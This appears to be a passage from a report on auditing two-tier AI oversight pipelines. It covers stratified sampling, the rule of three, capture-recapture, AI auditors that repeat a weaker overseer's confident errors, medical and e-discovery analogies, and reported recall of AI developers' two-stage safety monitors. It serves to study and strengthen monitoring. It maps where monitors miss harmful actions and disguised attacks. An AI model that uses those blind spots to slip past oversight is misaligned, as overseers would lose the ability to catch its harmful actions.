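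Later events can reveal mistakes that no reader would notice. *AutoRefine* (2026) trains judges of computer code using records of whether developers adopted or abandoned each change. To test how well a model could clean up such records, the researchers reversed a quarter of the labels and asked Claude Opus 4.8 to set aside suspicious ones. On 127 tasks where reading the code could not reveal the failures, it kept 10 of the 11 failing changes that had been relabelled as passing. The researchers had told it to favour keeping good changes, so a stricter reader might catch more, but the missing information would still have to come from running the code.

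Outcomes take time to appear, however, and may have other causes. For example, a team may abandon a sound change because its priorities shift. Outcomes are also missing for actions that never happen. If an overseer stops an agent from deleting a directory, nobody finds out whether the deletion would have done harm.

Formal checks, such as unit tests or a comparison with a known answer, are easy to repeat and do not depend on anyone's opinion, but they are only as good as the rule they apply. Land and Bikel flagged between 1% and 3% of RM-Bench's mathematics pairs, whose labels come from matching final answers. They flagged 21% of the RewardBench 2 items that test precise instructions, where a program checks whether a response meets a stated constraint. A response can pass that check while missing the point of the request.

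If none of these is good enough, an organisation can report a range. Since j lies between 0 and h, the formula for shared errors implies that

measured accuracy − h ≤ true accuracy ≤ measured accuracy + h,

however the overseer's errors and the labeller's are related. A score of 78% with up to 15% of labels wrong means a true accuracy between 63% and 93%. Having a panel judge a random sample of escalated cases, including those where the overseer matches the label, would narrow the range.

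Latent class models can give a single figure instead. They treat the right answer as unknown and estimate each judge's accuracy from the pattern of agreement between judges. But Umemneku Chikere and colleagues cite studies in which models with different assumptions about shared errors fitted the data well yet gave different accuracies, so a good fit doesn't show that the estimate is right.

### Cases on which experts disagree

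Some cases have no single right answer, even for a perfect reference. If 60% of qualified reviewers would allow a post and 40% would remove it, no verdict can match a randomly chosen reviewer more than 60% of the time. If a fifth of the cases in a set were like this and the rest were clear, an overseer that always chose the majority view would score only 92%. Escalation raises the share of such cases, which lowers the best possible score.

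Contested cases should therefore have a separate category in the reference. On JudgeBench, 24 of GPT-6's verdicts were errors according to the labels. The adjudicator confirmed 5 of these errors, overturned 2 and was undecided on 17. Counting every undecided item among the disputed ones against GPT-6 gives an accuracy of 92.6%, and counting them all in its favour gives 98.6%. Reporting both figures and the number of contested cases is more informative than marking each contested case right or wrong.

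Collecting more opinions on these cases may not help. *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels* (Lail, 2026) separates a judge's uncertainty into real disagreement among experts and the judge's own ignorance, and more labels can reduce only the ignorance. On a dataset of human disagreements, choosing items for expert labelling by ignorance alone removed 83% more error than choosing by total uncertainty, for the same number of labels. A simpler rule, sending experts the items with the fewest labels so far, did as well. Where experts disagree, an organisation has to decide which view its policy favours before it can score an overseer on following that policy.

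## Estimating errors in the cases that were never escalated

Even perfect reference labels reveal mistakes only in cases that somebody checks. In a working pipeline, nobody checks the cases the weaker overseer retains, so its confident mistakes go undetected. In the three-band example, the weaker overseer makes about 44 mistakes on the cases it retains, and the stronger one makes about 40 on the cases it receives. A perfect expert who reviewed every escalated case would find all of the stronger overseer's mistakes but none of the weaker one's.

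A low error count among escalated cases therefore doesn't show that errors are rare in the rest. If the weaker overseer becomes overconfident, as the small model did on corrupted images, and escalates fewer cases, that count can fall while the total number of errors rises.

Complaints reveal some of these mistakes, but mostly those where the overseer blocked something harmless. A user will object at once to a blocked command, but may not notice for months that a coding agent has deleted the wrong backup.

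Labels on the escalated cases put only very wide limits on the pipeline's composite error rate. Suppose a pipeline handles 100,000 cases and escalates 10,000, and perfect labels show that the stronger overseer got 2,000 of those wrong. The composite error rate could then be anywhere from 2% to 92%, depending on how many of the 90,000 retained cases are wrong. Labelling 800 of the retained cases would narrow that range by less than a percentage point. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) distinguishes such limits, which follow from the observed labels alone, from the much tighter estimates that random sampling allows.

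### How large a random audit has to be

An audit sample consists of retained cases that the organisation draws with known probabilities and has somebody judge again. In the simplest design, every retained case has the same chance of selection. If the auditor finds k wrong verdicts among n cases, the estimated error rate is r = k/n, with an approximate 95% interval of

r ± 1.96 × √(r(1 − r)/n).

For example, 20 errors in 1,000 cases give an estimate of 2%, with an interval from 1.1% to 2.9%.

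The number of labels an audit needs hardly depends on N, the number of retained cases. *Governance by Evidence* (2025) audited a sample of n = 1,000 from N = 19,405 automatically classified research papers, and multiplies the margin of error by √((N − n)/(N − 1)) because the sample comes from a finite set. This reduces the margin by about 3%, and would reduce it by about half a percent for 1,000 cases out of 90,000. Auditing a million retained cases therefore takes about as many labels as auditing 90,000 for the same margin of error.

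The formula fails when errors are rare. If the auditor finds none, the formula gives an interval of zero width around 0%, even though the weaker overseer may have made errors in cases the audit didn't sample. A better approach is to find the highest error rate that would still leave a 5% chance of finding no errors. At an error rate of r, the chance of finding no errors in n cases is (1 − r)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for r gives a 95% upper bound of about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. This is called the rule of three.

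The table gives the sample sizes for rates of 1% and 0.1%.

| Aim | 1% | 0.1% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Show that the rate is below this, if the audit finds no errors | 300 | 3,000 |
| Show the same if it finds one error | 475 | 4,750 |
| Show the same if it finds two errors | 630 | 6,300 |
| Estimate a rate of this size to within half its value | 1,500 | 15,400 |

Planning around the first row is optimistic. If the true rate is 0.5%, an audit of 300 cases has a 78% chance of finding at least one error, in which case the organisation will need a larger sample to show that the rate is below 1%.

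A single error rate can also hide the mistakes that matter most. Suppose 500 of the 90,000 retained cases are harmful actions and the weaker overseer approved 200 of them. If it made no other mistakes, its error rate is about 0.2%, but it missed 40% of the harmful actions. An audit of 400 random cases would find about one of these mistakes on average. *Not All Mislabels Are Equal* (2026) makes the same point about checking datasets, where the overall rate of wrong labels doesn't show how many are in each class. An organisation knows before the audit how many cases received each verdict, so it can sample approvals and refusals separately and report an error rate for each.

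### Sampling confident and borderline cases separately

The weaker overseer's confidence is available for every retained case, and errors are usually more common where it is low. An organisation can divide the cases into groups, or strata, by confidence and audit each stratum at a different rate. Suppose 80,000 of the 90,000 retained cases are high-confidence and 10,000 are borderline, just above the threshold for keeping them. The auditor checks 400 of each.

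| Retained cases | Number | Audited | Errors found | Cases each audited case represents | Estimated errors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| High-confidence | 80,000 | 400 | 2 | 200 | 400 |
| Borderline | 10,000 | 400 | 24 | 25 | 600 |
| All | 90,000 | 800 | 26 | | 1,000 |

Each error is weighted by the inverse of its selection probability, so it counts as 200 errors if the case was high-confidence (a 1 in 200 chance of selection) and 25 if it was borderline (a 1 in 25 chance). This gives an estimate of 1,000 errors in the 90,000 retained cases, or 1.1%. Pooling the samples without weights gives 26 errors in 800 cases, or 3.25%, which is almost three times the weighted estimate because borderline cases make up half of the sample but only a ninth of the retained cases.

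*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* explains that the estimate is valid because of random sampling within each stratum and weighting by the stratum's size. Poor confidence scores make the strata less useful but don't invalidate the estimate.

The 95% interval for the 1.1% runs from about 0.4% to 1.8%. It is rough because it depends so heavily on the only two errors found in the high-confidence sample. That sample contributes 85% of the variance because each of its errors represents so many cases. A simple random sample of 800 would have had a margin of 0.73 points instead of 0.67, so stratifying gained little precision. Its main benefit is a separate error rate for the borderline cases. That rate is 6%, which could be a reason to raise the threshold and escalate more of them.

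*CleanScore* (2026), which concerns audits of AI benchmarks, recommends giving more of the sample to strata that have a large weight and vary a lot. In this example, the best split of 800 cases would be about 560 high-confidence and 240 borderline, which narrows the margin to 0.62 points. An organisation doesn't know the error rates beforehand, so it has to estimate them from a pilot. *CleanScore* advises using the pilot data to fix the allocation, not the results of the final audit.

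Every retained case needs some chance of being audited, even a small one. Auditing only borderline cases finds 12 times as many errors per case, but it misses the estimated 400 errors among the high-confidence cases, which are 40% of all errors. If the error rate among high-confidence cases rose from 0.5% to 5%, there would be 3,600 more wrong verdicts, and the results of the borderline audit would not change. Inverse-probability weighting can't correct this, because the high-confidence cases have zero probability of being selected.

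*The AI Disclosure Paradox* (2026), a study of what companies disclose about AI, used models to sort passages from company filings. A first audit covered 200 of the 2,000 passages in a pilot, including 120 of the 223 that the models had classed as positive and 59 of the 1,740 for which no model had voted. Each mistake found in the second group represented about 29 passages, compared with about 2 in the first. The researchers later sampled another 800 passages and kept the selection probabilities.

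They also used the labels on all 1,000 passages to refine the models' instructions and settings. This is a sensible use of an audit, but the same passages then can't provide an independent estimate of the refined system's error rate. An organisation that retunes its weaker overseer after an audit has to draw a new sample to measure the result.

Selection probabilities can also vary from case to case, such as when the chance of an audit falls smoothly as confidence rises. *Don't Match the Noise* (2026) uses inverse-probability weights for audits that favour uncertain cases and notes that very small probabilities produce very large weights. A single error in a case with a very large weight could then dominate the estimate. The paper's experiments therefore divide the weighted error count by the sum of the sampled cases' weights instead of the known total number of cases, which introduces a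 slight bias but reduces the variance. In the two-stratum example the two methods agree, since the weights of the 800 cases add up to 90,000. If the organisation records each probability, it can also reuse the labels later to estimate how a different deferral rule would have performed.

Many organisations would rather audit a few cases every day than run one large study. If they check an ordinary 95% interval daily and stop as soon as it looks good, the interval is unreliable, because each check is another chance to be misled. *Not All Mislabels Are Equal* uses confidence sequences, intervals that stay valid however often they are checked. Its method chooses a stratum at each step, favouring large strata where the predicted score is uncertain, and weights the expert's finding by the inverse of the selection probability. A poor choice of strata slows the audit but doesn't invalidate the interval.

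### Two auditors and the errors that both miss

All these estimates assume that the auditor recognises every wrong verdict. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, recommends the rule of three for studies that observed no harm, but also tells researchers to ask how thorough the detection methods were. The same question applies to the auditor's methods when an audit finds no wrong verdicts.

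If two auditors check the same cases, the overlap between their findings indicates how many errors both missed. Klazar (2025), in *Cardinalities in proofreading*, analyses an estimate that the mathematician George Pólya proposed in 1975. Suppose a text has e errors, and two proofreaders find each one with probabilities p and q. The first finds about a = pe errors and the second about b = qe. If they work independently, both find about c = pqe of the same errors. Then

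ab/c = (pe × qe) / pqe = e,

so the total can be estimated without knowing how good either proofreader is. Ecologists call this method capture-recapture, because they use it to count animals that they catch, mark and try to catch again.

Suppose two auditors each judge the same 2,000 retained cases. One finds 24 errors, the other finds 20, and 16 appear on both lists. The estimated total is 24 × 20 / 16 = 30. The auditors found 28 different errors between them, so they probably missed about two. The estimated error rate is 1.5%, compared with 1.2% from the first auditor alone.

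The result depends on the two auditors finding errors independently. If there were another 30 errors that neither could recognise, such as persuasive wrong answers that deceive both, the expected counts would be the same, so the estimate would still be 30 when the true number was 60. The estimate also tends to be too low when some errors are harder for both auditors to find. If there are 30 obvious errors and 30 subtle ones, and each auditor finds 90% of the obvious errors and 30% of the subtle ones, the expected estimate is 48 instead of 60.

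When auditors have opposite strengths, the estimate is too high instead of too low. Suppose there are 30 mistakes about code and 30 about facts. One auditor finds 90% of the code mistakes and 30% of the factual ones, and the other finds 30% and 90%. Their lists overlap less than independent lists would, so the estimate is about 80 mistakes when the true total is 60.

*Models of linkage error for capture-recapture estimation without clerical reviews* (2024) gives the standard assumptions. One is that at least one of the two lists has the same chance of including every item. So if one auditor finds obvious and subtle errors equally often, the estimate works even when the other finds mostly obvious ones, provided the two work independently. Another assumption is that neither list contains items that don't belong there, so somebody has to confirm that each reported error is real before the auditors'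 counts go into the formula.

False reports matter a great deal when errors are rare. If an auditor is right 95% of the time on every kind of case and the weaker overseer is wrong on 0.5% of retained cases, the auditor will disagree with it on about 5.5% of them, and about 91% of those disagreements will be the auditor's mistakes. An expert who settles every disagreement can remove the false reports but, as in discrepancy analysis, won't see errors where the auditor agreed with the weaker overseer.

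### When the auditor repeats the mistake

The stronger overseer is an obvious choice of auditor because it is already part of the pipeline, but it will find only a share 1 − s of the weaker overseer's errors, where s is the share it repeats. With two possible verdicts, s is the stronger overseer's error rate on the cases the weaker one got wrong. With more than two, the stronger overseer may give a different wrong answer, which still creates a disagreement that somebody can investigate.

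If the true error rate is r, the auditor finds errors at a rate of r(1 − s), even in an unlimited sample. The upper bound from a clean audit of n cases becomes

3 / (n × (1 − s)).

An audit of 3,000 cases that finds no errors appears to show that the error rate is below 0.1%. If the auditor repeats half of the weaker overseer's errors, the upper bound rises to 0.2%. If it repeats 96% of them, the bound is 2.5%, which is weaker than the bound a perfect auditor could establish by finding no errors in 120 cases.

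*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when models graded other models, each judge overstated the accuracy of models less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it would have given the same answer. The effect was especially strong for models from the judge's own provider. Since a stronger overseer usually audits a weaker one, an AI auditor will tend to overstate the weaker overseer's accuracy on the cases that were never escalated.

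In Li and colleagues' replay, GPT-6 almost always agreed with JEV on the items where JEV's confidence was exactly 1, so an audit by GPT-6 would have exposed at most two errors. According to the benchmarks' labels, JEV was wrong on several dozen of those items. Some of those labels are probably wrong, so the true share of errors that GPT-6 repeated may be lower than these counts suggest.

### How often language models repeat a confident error

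Rao and Callison-Burch measured repeated errors directly. In September 2026 they compared JEV with three fast, lower-priced language models: GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. In October they added a more expensive model from each of the three companies, along with Perplexity's Decider.

The judges scored 5,003 items, each a text paired with one criterion. The items formed nine panels from seven benchmarks with human judgments. Two panels had yes-or-no criteria, for students' chemistry answers and a chatbot's replies about health. The other seven mostly used ordered levels and covered learners' essays, conversations, assistants' replies and long answers to questions. All the judges received the same wording for each criterion, with no examples or tuning.

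The researchers took JEV's 12 most confident errors from each of the seven panels with ordered levels. They then counted how often the other models had given the same wrong answer on those 84 items. Some matches would occur by coincidence, for instance because a model gives low scores to everything. To allow for this, they calculated how often each model gave that answer on other items with the same criterion and human label.

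| Models checking JEV's 84 most confident errors | Verdicts repeating JEV's answer | Expected if errors were independent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Three fast models | 242 of 252 (96.0%) | 50.3% |
| The same models at high reasoning effort | 245 of 252 (97.2%) | 51.2% |
| Three higher-tier models | 238 of 251 (94.8%) | 52.0% |

Using a more expensive model or more reasoning made almost no difference. But the higher-tier models were not reliably more accurate than the fast ones. Two of the three were older than their cheaper counterparts, and none was its company's flagship, so the result may not hold for a much stronger auditor.

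Combining the fast models didn't help either, because their median verdict matched JEV's answer on 82 of the 84 items. Capture-recapture would also have failed, because Luna disagreed with JEV on only 3 items and Gemini on only 4. If they had found just one error in common, the estimated total would have been 12 errors.

The fast models repeated JEV's errors more often when JEV was more confident. They repeated between 58% and 68% of all its errors, depending on the panel, but between 81% and 93% of its errors in the top quarter of the confidence scale. These confident verdicts most need auditing because a cascade does not escalate them, but they are also where a language model is least useful as an auditor.

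This also distorts a stratified estimate. In the example with 90,000 retained cases, suppose the auditor repeats half of the borderline errors and 90% of the high-confidence ones. The estimated 600 borderline errors are then half of the real 1,200, and the estimated 400 high-confidence errors are a tenth of the real 4,000. The true error rate is 5.8% instead of 1.1%, and more than three quarters of the errors are in the high-confidence cases.

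The two yes-or-no panels show what an audit by a language model would have found. On the health panel, the best cascade retained 270 of JEV's verdicts, and 37 of them were wrong. Gemini was right on only 10 of those 37 and repeated the other 27 errors (73%). It also disagreed with 18 of JEV's correct verdicts. An organisation that treated every disagreement as an error would have estimated an error rate of 10.4%, fairly close to the true 13.7%, but most of those disagreements were Gemini's mistakes. On the chemistry panel, Gemini was right on 26 of the 121 retained errors and disagreed with 63 correct verdicts.

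Shared errors also limited a cascade's gains, because on most panels JEV kept few correct verdicts that the second stage would have got wrong. Even with thresholds chosen on the same items used for scoring, cascades from JEV to a fast model beat the best single judge by at most 2.7 points. With the higher-tier models as the second stage, the largest gain over the best judge of either tier was 1.7 points. Cascades still saved money, since on seven of the nine panels one came close to the best fast model's accuracy for less than half its cost.

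The pattern was weaker for the Decider's confident errors. The fast models repeated 86.5% of them, compared with an expected 47.9%. On the learners' essays, though, they repeated slightly fewer than expected, so the overlap varies across pairs of judges and tasks.

### Are the repeated answers really wrong?

The 96.0% depends on human labels, some of which are open to dispute. On the panels with several raters, the raters disagreed about 62 of JEV's 72 most confident errors. When all the models agree and the raters are divided, the models' answer may be reasonable.

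The raters may also have followed conventions that the models were never given. In one set of conversations, one criterion was whether a reply made good use of a given fact, but three of the conversations had only a placeholder where the fact should have been. The raters marked the criterion as met on all 18 replies to those three conversations, while JEV marked it as unmet on 16. JEV's marking was reasonable given the criterion's wording. Likewise, raters trained to score essays by English learners may be more lenient about grammar than the written level descriptions suggest. Rao and Callison-Burch identified these conventions by examining the errors afterwards, so they treat the explanation as exploratory.

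On the health panel, the researchers separately took 12 errors where JEV's probabilities were most extreme. The fast models repeated JEV's answer in 32 of 36 verdicts, against 10 expected. The physicians had been unanimous on 11 of the 12 items, so disputed labels can't explain all of this agreement. This is good evidence of shared mistakes, but the sample is very small.

The 96% figure therefore shouldn't serve as a general value for s, because it comes from the most confident errors on tasks that often involve taste or convention. On JudgeBench, where careful reasoning can settle the answer, GPT-6 repeated only 20% of JEV's errors. An organisation has to measure s for its own auditor and kind of case, preferably on confident errors.

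### Finding the errors that models share

Because the stronger overseer may repeat the weaker one's mistakes, the audit needs some other source of truth. Using several language models is a limited remedy. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten AI judges. A standard formula for the number of independent judges that would carry the same information gives

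10 / (1 + 9 × 0.21) = 3.5.

The dependence was even stronger among the accurate frontier models tested, including models from different companies. The paper recommends using trusted examples to choose a voting method before applying it to new data.

A different kind of auditor is more promising, such as a specialist who knows the conventions that the reference labels follow, or a program that runs the code instead of reading it. But an auditor with a different design can still make the same mistakes, as the language models did when they repeated JEV's errors.

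An organisation can test a candidate auditor by mixing known errors into its queue. These should be retained cases where the weaker overseer was confident but a trusted source has since shown that it was wrong. The share of these errors the auditor misses is an estimate of s. The auditor should not know which cases are tests or see the weaker overseer's verdict. The estimate may still be too low, because errors that somebody has already discovered are probably easier to find than the rest.

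Verified outcomes can supply some of these known errors. Suppose later events show that 50 retained verdicts were wrong, and an auditor who judges the same cases without knowing the outcomes identifies 20 of them. The auditor's detection rate is then 40%, and s is 60%. This is capture-recapture, with later events used in place of a second auditor. It requires events to expose the errors the auditor would miss as readily as the errors the auditor would find, so it fails if the outcomes reveal only obvious failures.

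When no outcome is available, a small set of expert labels can correct a large AI audit. The AI auditor checks every retained case, and experts judge a random sample of the same cases, including those where the two AI overseers agree. The corrected estimate is

share of all retained cases that the AI auditor marks as errors + (share of the sample that experts mark as errors − share of the sample that the AI auditor marks as errors).

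Suppose the AI auditor marks 1,080 of the 90,000 cases as errors, or 1.2%. Experts judge 1,000 of the cases and find 22 errors. The AI auditor had marked 10 of those 1,000 as errors, 8 correctly and 2 falsely. The correction is (22 − 10)/1,000, or 1.2 points, which brings the corrected error rate to 2.4%.

The margin of error is 0.8 points, only slightly better than the 0.9 from the expert sample alone, because the AI auditor missed 14 of the 22 errors. If it had found 20 of them, with the same 2 false reports, the margin would have been 0.4 points. Reaching that margin without the auditor would have taken over 5,000 expert labels. An AI auditor that repeats the weaker overseer's mistakes therefore saves little expert work, but the correction keeps it from biasing the estimate.

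More AI checking can't make up for a small expert sample. *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026), which applies this kind of correction separately within strata, notes that with a fixed audit, labeling more records with a language model eventually stops improving precision. The high-confidence stratum should usually get most of the expert labels, because it has the most cases and an AI auditor is most likely to repeat the error there.

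## Evidence from review systems in routine use

Medicine and law used tiered review long before AI developers did, and both have ways to look for mistakes in the cases that the first check settled.

### Patients who never get the definitive test

Doctors usually recommend a prostate biopsy only to men whose blood test is above a set level. Most men with a lower result never learn whether they have cancer, so studies that compare the blood test with biopsies have little information about the cancers it misses. Researchers call this problem verification bias. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites a review that found it in 54% of 112 studies in major medical journals.

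Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, explain the problem with an invented group of 500 patients who have a scan for cancer. The scan looks abnormal for 100 patients, 75 of whom have a biopsy, and normal for the other 400, 40 of whom have a biopsy.

| Scan | Biopsy finds disease | Biopsy finds no disease | Estimated disease among all patients | Estimated no disease among all patients |
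| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Abnormal | 50 | 25 | 66.7 | 33.3 |
| Normal | 5 | 35 | 50 | 350 |

Among the patients who had a biopsy, the scan was abnormal for 50 of the 55 with disease (91% sensitivity) and normal for 35 of the 60 without disease (58% specificity). But these patients do not represent the 500 well, because three quarters of those with abnormal scans had a biopsy and only a tenth of those with normal scans did.

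The correction Begg and Greenes proposed in 1983 takes the disease rate among biopsied patients with each scan result and applies it to all patients with that result, which gives the last two columns. Sensitivity is then 66.7/116.7, or 57%, and specificity is 350/383.3, or 91%. The scan therefore misses 43% of cancers, many more than it first seemed to. A stratified audit uses the same weighting. Here, each of the five cancers found in patients with a normal scan counts as ten.

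The correction assumes that nothing except the scan result influenced who had a biopsy. If doctors had biopsied 40 of the patients with normal scans because they looked unwell, and only 2% of the other 360 had cancer, there would be about 12 cancers behind normal scans instead of 50, and the true sensitivity would be about 85%. Researchers could also allow for the symptoms or impressions that worried the doctors, but only if the doctors had recorded them.

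An automated pipeline has an advantage here because its deferral rule is known and its software can log every score the rule uses. But if nobody audits the retained cases, there is no equivalent of the 40 biopsies from which to calculate the correction.

Even 40 biopsies give an unstable estimate. If they had found two cancers instead of five, the corrected sensitivity would be 77%. It would be 87% with one cancer and 100% with none. Cronin and Vickers found the same instability in published work. One study of a test for the virus that causes cervical cancer reported a corrected sensitivity of 100%, based on 122 definitive examinations among 435 participants. A single missed case among those examined would have lowered it to 70%. The estimate from a heart study with 32 known misses was much more stable. Changing that number to 25 or 40 would have moved its corrected sensitivity of 65% by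 only about 3 points.

The method also assumes the biopsy is always right, so it estimates the weaker overseer's mistakes but not the stronger overseer's accuracy on the cases it receives.

### Rescreening cervical smears

In cervical smear laboratories, a cytotechnologist, a specialist in reading cell samples, examines each slide and passes suspicious ones to a pathologist. US federal rules also require a supervisor or another suitably experienced cytotechnologist to re-examine at least 10% of the cases that cytotechnologists judged negative, so the second look at negative results doesn't depend on a doctor's suspicion.

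A random 10% review can be expected to catch at most a tenth of the misses, so it is much better at measuring errors than at correcting them. Suppose a laboratory has reported 20,000 slides as negative, and 96 of those reports are wrong. A random review of 2,000 slides would include about 10 of the 96. Even if the second reader overlooked nothing, about 86 patients would still have a wrong result.

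Laboratories can find more errors by choosing slides from patients at higher risk. In a proposed standard, New York State's Clinical Laboratory Evaluation Program (2016) asked for a mixture of randomly selected negatives and cases from patients at increased risk of cervical cancer. In the invented laboratory, suppose 1,000 slides come from high-risk patients and 2% of these are wrong, compared with 0.4% of the other 19,000. A review of 500 high-risk slides and 1,500 others would include about 16 errors, compared with about 10 in a random sample of 2,000. As in any stratified audit, the laboratory then has to weight the errors to account for how it chose the slides, or it will overstate its error rate.

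Rescreening also cannot detect errors made in taking the smear, no matter which slides are rescreened. If the smear contains none of the patient's abnormal cells, every reader will agree that the slide is normal, although the patient has the disease. A second reader who knows that a colleague has already passed every slide may look less carefully, which would make the error rate seem lower than it is.

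### Breast screening and cancers that appear later

In many breast screening programmes, two radiologists read each mammogram independently. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* says that a consensus conference or arbitration may also be necessary. Mammograms on which the radiologists disagree are thus a kind of escalated case, and the panel that settles them is the stronger overseer.

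The panel's accuracy on these disputed mammograms is hard to compare with its accuracy on ordinary ones, because it doesn't read the mammograms on which the two radiologists agreed, and routine records therefore contain no score for it on those cases. Even on the disputed mammograms, its misses take much longer to discover than its false alarms. Further tests soon show whether the panel was right to recall a woman, but a woman it clears has no further tests, so a missed cancer may stay hidden until it causes symptoms.

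Screening programmes do have a delayed check on everyone they clear, because some women are diagnosed with cancer after developing symptoms before their next appointment. These interval cancers can follow any negative result, whether or not the readers disagreed. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* reports that the German programme detected about 70% of cancers between 2011 and 2016, despite double reading.

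The MASAI trial in Sweden used interval cancers to test a new form of tiered review. It randomly assigned women to standard double reading or to reading with AI support. In the AI group, software scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. A radiologist read every mammogram, with help from the software, so the trial's design differs from a cascade in which an AI model settles the easy cases alone.

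*Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, gives the trial's early safety results for the first 80,033 participants. Radiologists found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.1 with standard reading, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* (2026) gives the later detection rates, which were 6.4 per 1,000 with AI support and 5.0 without. Radiologists' reading workload was 44% lower with AI support.

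In the latest results, the AI group had 12% fewer interval cancers, but the difference was not statistically significant. The trial aimed to show that AI-supported reading was not worse than double reading. Sensitivity was 6.7 points higher with AI support, and specificity was 98.5%. This is strong evidence about the pipeline as a whole, because women were assigned to it at random and the interval cancers came from every route. The totals don't show how many of the remaining misses were on mammograms read by one radiologist and how many were on those read by two.

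Not every interval cancer is a miss, because some tumours grow between appointments. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (Subelack, Morant and colleagues, 2025), radiologists re-examined the screening mammograms of 119 women with interval cancers and saw signs of cancer in 31% and nothing abnormal in the rest. In a similar review of 46 interval cancers, *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms*, radiologists classed 17% as missed and 41% as truly negative, and saw signs of varying significance in the rest. Those reviewers knew that each woman had developed cancer, which makes faint signs easier to see.

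This dilutes comparisons between programmes. If 31% of the interval cancers in MASAI's standard group had been visible, and AI support had prevented only visible ones, a 12% reduction in the total would mean it prevented 39% of the visible ones. The count also omits some misses, because a slow-growing cancer that radiologists overlook may cause no symptoms before the next appointment, where finding it counts as a success.

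The choice of cancers matters even more when researchers test the scoring software alone. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compared two versions of the kind of software used in MASAI. The newer version gave its highest score to 93.5% of screen-detected cancers, up from 87.1% for the older one, but to only 44.5% of interval cancers, down from 45.0%.

A test on screen-detected cancers alone would therefore show a clear improvement and very few misses. Radiologists had already found these cancers, so the test leaves out the ones on which they most need help. If interval cancers made up 30% of all cancers, roughly the share that German screening did not detect, the newer version would have given its highest score to 79% of the total. Some of the remaining 21% would have been invisible to any reader.

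### Searching the discarded documents

Lawsuits often require each side to hand over relevant documents from collections too large for people to read in full. Grossman and Cormack (2018), in *Technology-Assisted Review in Electronic Discovery*, describe the review of these collections as finding the documents that meet criteria the opposing side typically sets. Keyword searches or ranking software filter out most of the collection, and people read what remains.

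In an elusion test, somebody reads a random sample of the discarded documents, known as the null set. The share of the sample that is relevant is the elusion rate. In January 2023, a court order in a patent dispute over portable fans required the company Deal Genius to redo its search for relevant emails and then run an elusion test. According to the decision on FindLaw, the test was to cover documents that four of the search queries had not picked up. The law firm Sidley, in its summary of the case, defines the null set more broadly, also including documents that the searches found but human reviewers rejected.

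The broader definition covers mistakes by both tiers. A sample of only the documents that the search discarded can't reveal relevant ones that a person read and wrongly rejected. In AI oversight, the equivalent sample would cover the retained cases but not the escalated ones.

A low elusion rate can also be misleading on its own. Suppose a collection has 100,000 documents, software discards 90,000 of them, and 1% of those are relevant. That is 900 missed documents. If the whole collection contains 9,000 relevant documents, the software has lost a tenth of them, but if it contains only 1,800, the software has lost half. Lawyers therefore also want to know recall, the share of all relevant documents that the review found. (Medical researchers call the same quantity sensitivity.)

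ACEDS, an association of e-discovery specialists, warns in *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution* that sampling only the null set, the documents the software excluded as not relevant, can overestimate recall. Suppose the software excludes 900 relevant documents, and people read the 10,000 documents it kept and mark 4,000 as relevant. Recall appears to be 4,000/4,900, or 82%. But if 400 of those 4,000 are not relevant, and the readers rejected 500 relevant documents, the review found only 3,600 of 5,000 relevant documents, so its true recall is 72%. ACEDS recommends also sampling the documents that people accepted and rejected.

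Software companies have built this choice into their products. Relativity's *Project Validation and Elusion Testing* describes one test that samples only unread documents below the software's cutoff and another that samples the whole collection. The second test also estimates recall and precision (the share of documents marked relevant that are relevant). Relativity recommends the second test to users unsure which to choose.

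In an elusion test, the side that has to hand over the documents usually reads the sample. If its lawyers take too narrow a view of what is relevant, they will apply the same view to the sample and find few mistakes. They also have an interest in finding few mistakes. Drawing the sample at random doesn't help with either problem.

### What AI developers report about two-stage monitors

AI developers now use tiered monitors to block dangerous requests and actions. The developers report recall in different ways and on different cases. The table covers monitors from three companies.

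| Monitor | Recall of first stage | Recall of second stage alone | Both stages together |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic, coding agent's actions | 93.4% on 52 real dangerous actions, 98.2% on 1,000 synthetic ones | Not reported | 83% on the real actions, 94.3% on the synthetic ones |
| OpenAI, biological threats | 96.0% at recognising biology conversations | 83.8% at recognising dangerous content in a deliberately hard set | Not reported with these results |
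| Google DeepMind, cyberattacks | 91.4% on short attack prompts, 57.5% on disguised ones | 91.4% and 79.4% on the same two sets | A weighted error rate that includes false alarms |

OpenAI published its figures in the August 2025 system card for GPT-5. A fast classifier decides whether a conversation concerns biology. If it does, a reasoning model decides whether the content is dangerous. OpenAI tested both for an earlier product, ChatGPT agent, and did not test them again for GPT-5.

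The product of the two recalls, 80%, is not the recall of the whole system, because the two were measured on different cases. The first covers biology conversations in general, most of which may be easy to recognise. The second comes from a hard set that included borderline cases and attacks an earlier version of the monitor had missed, so it may understate the reasoning model's recall on the conversations it normally receives. Even if both figures had come from the same dangerous conversations, the combined recall could range from 79.8%, if the two stages never missed the same conversation, to 83.8%, if the second stage also missed everything the first did.

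OpenAI also reviewed 60 successful attacks on the model by outside testers, ten from each of six types, and found that its output monitor would have blocked 58. It attributed the other two to grading errors. This is closer to a test of the complete system, but a sample of ten attacks per type gives little evidence of how often attacks of any type would get through.

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-stage system at Google DeepMind. The first stage is a probe, a small classifier that reads the internal activity of the Gemini model it protects. The probe's verdict stands when its score is below a low threshold or above a high one, and a separate Gemini model judges the prompts in between. Deferring 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower weighted error than using either the probe or Flash alone, though the margins of error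 were wide. Beyond a certain point, sending more prompts to Flash made the results worse.

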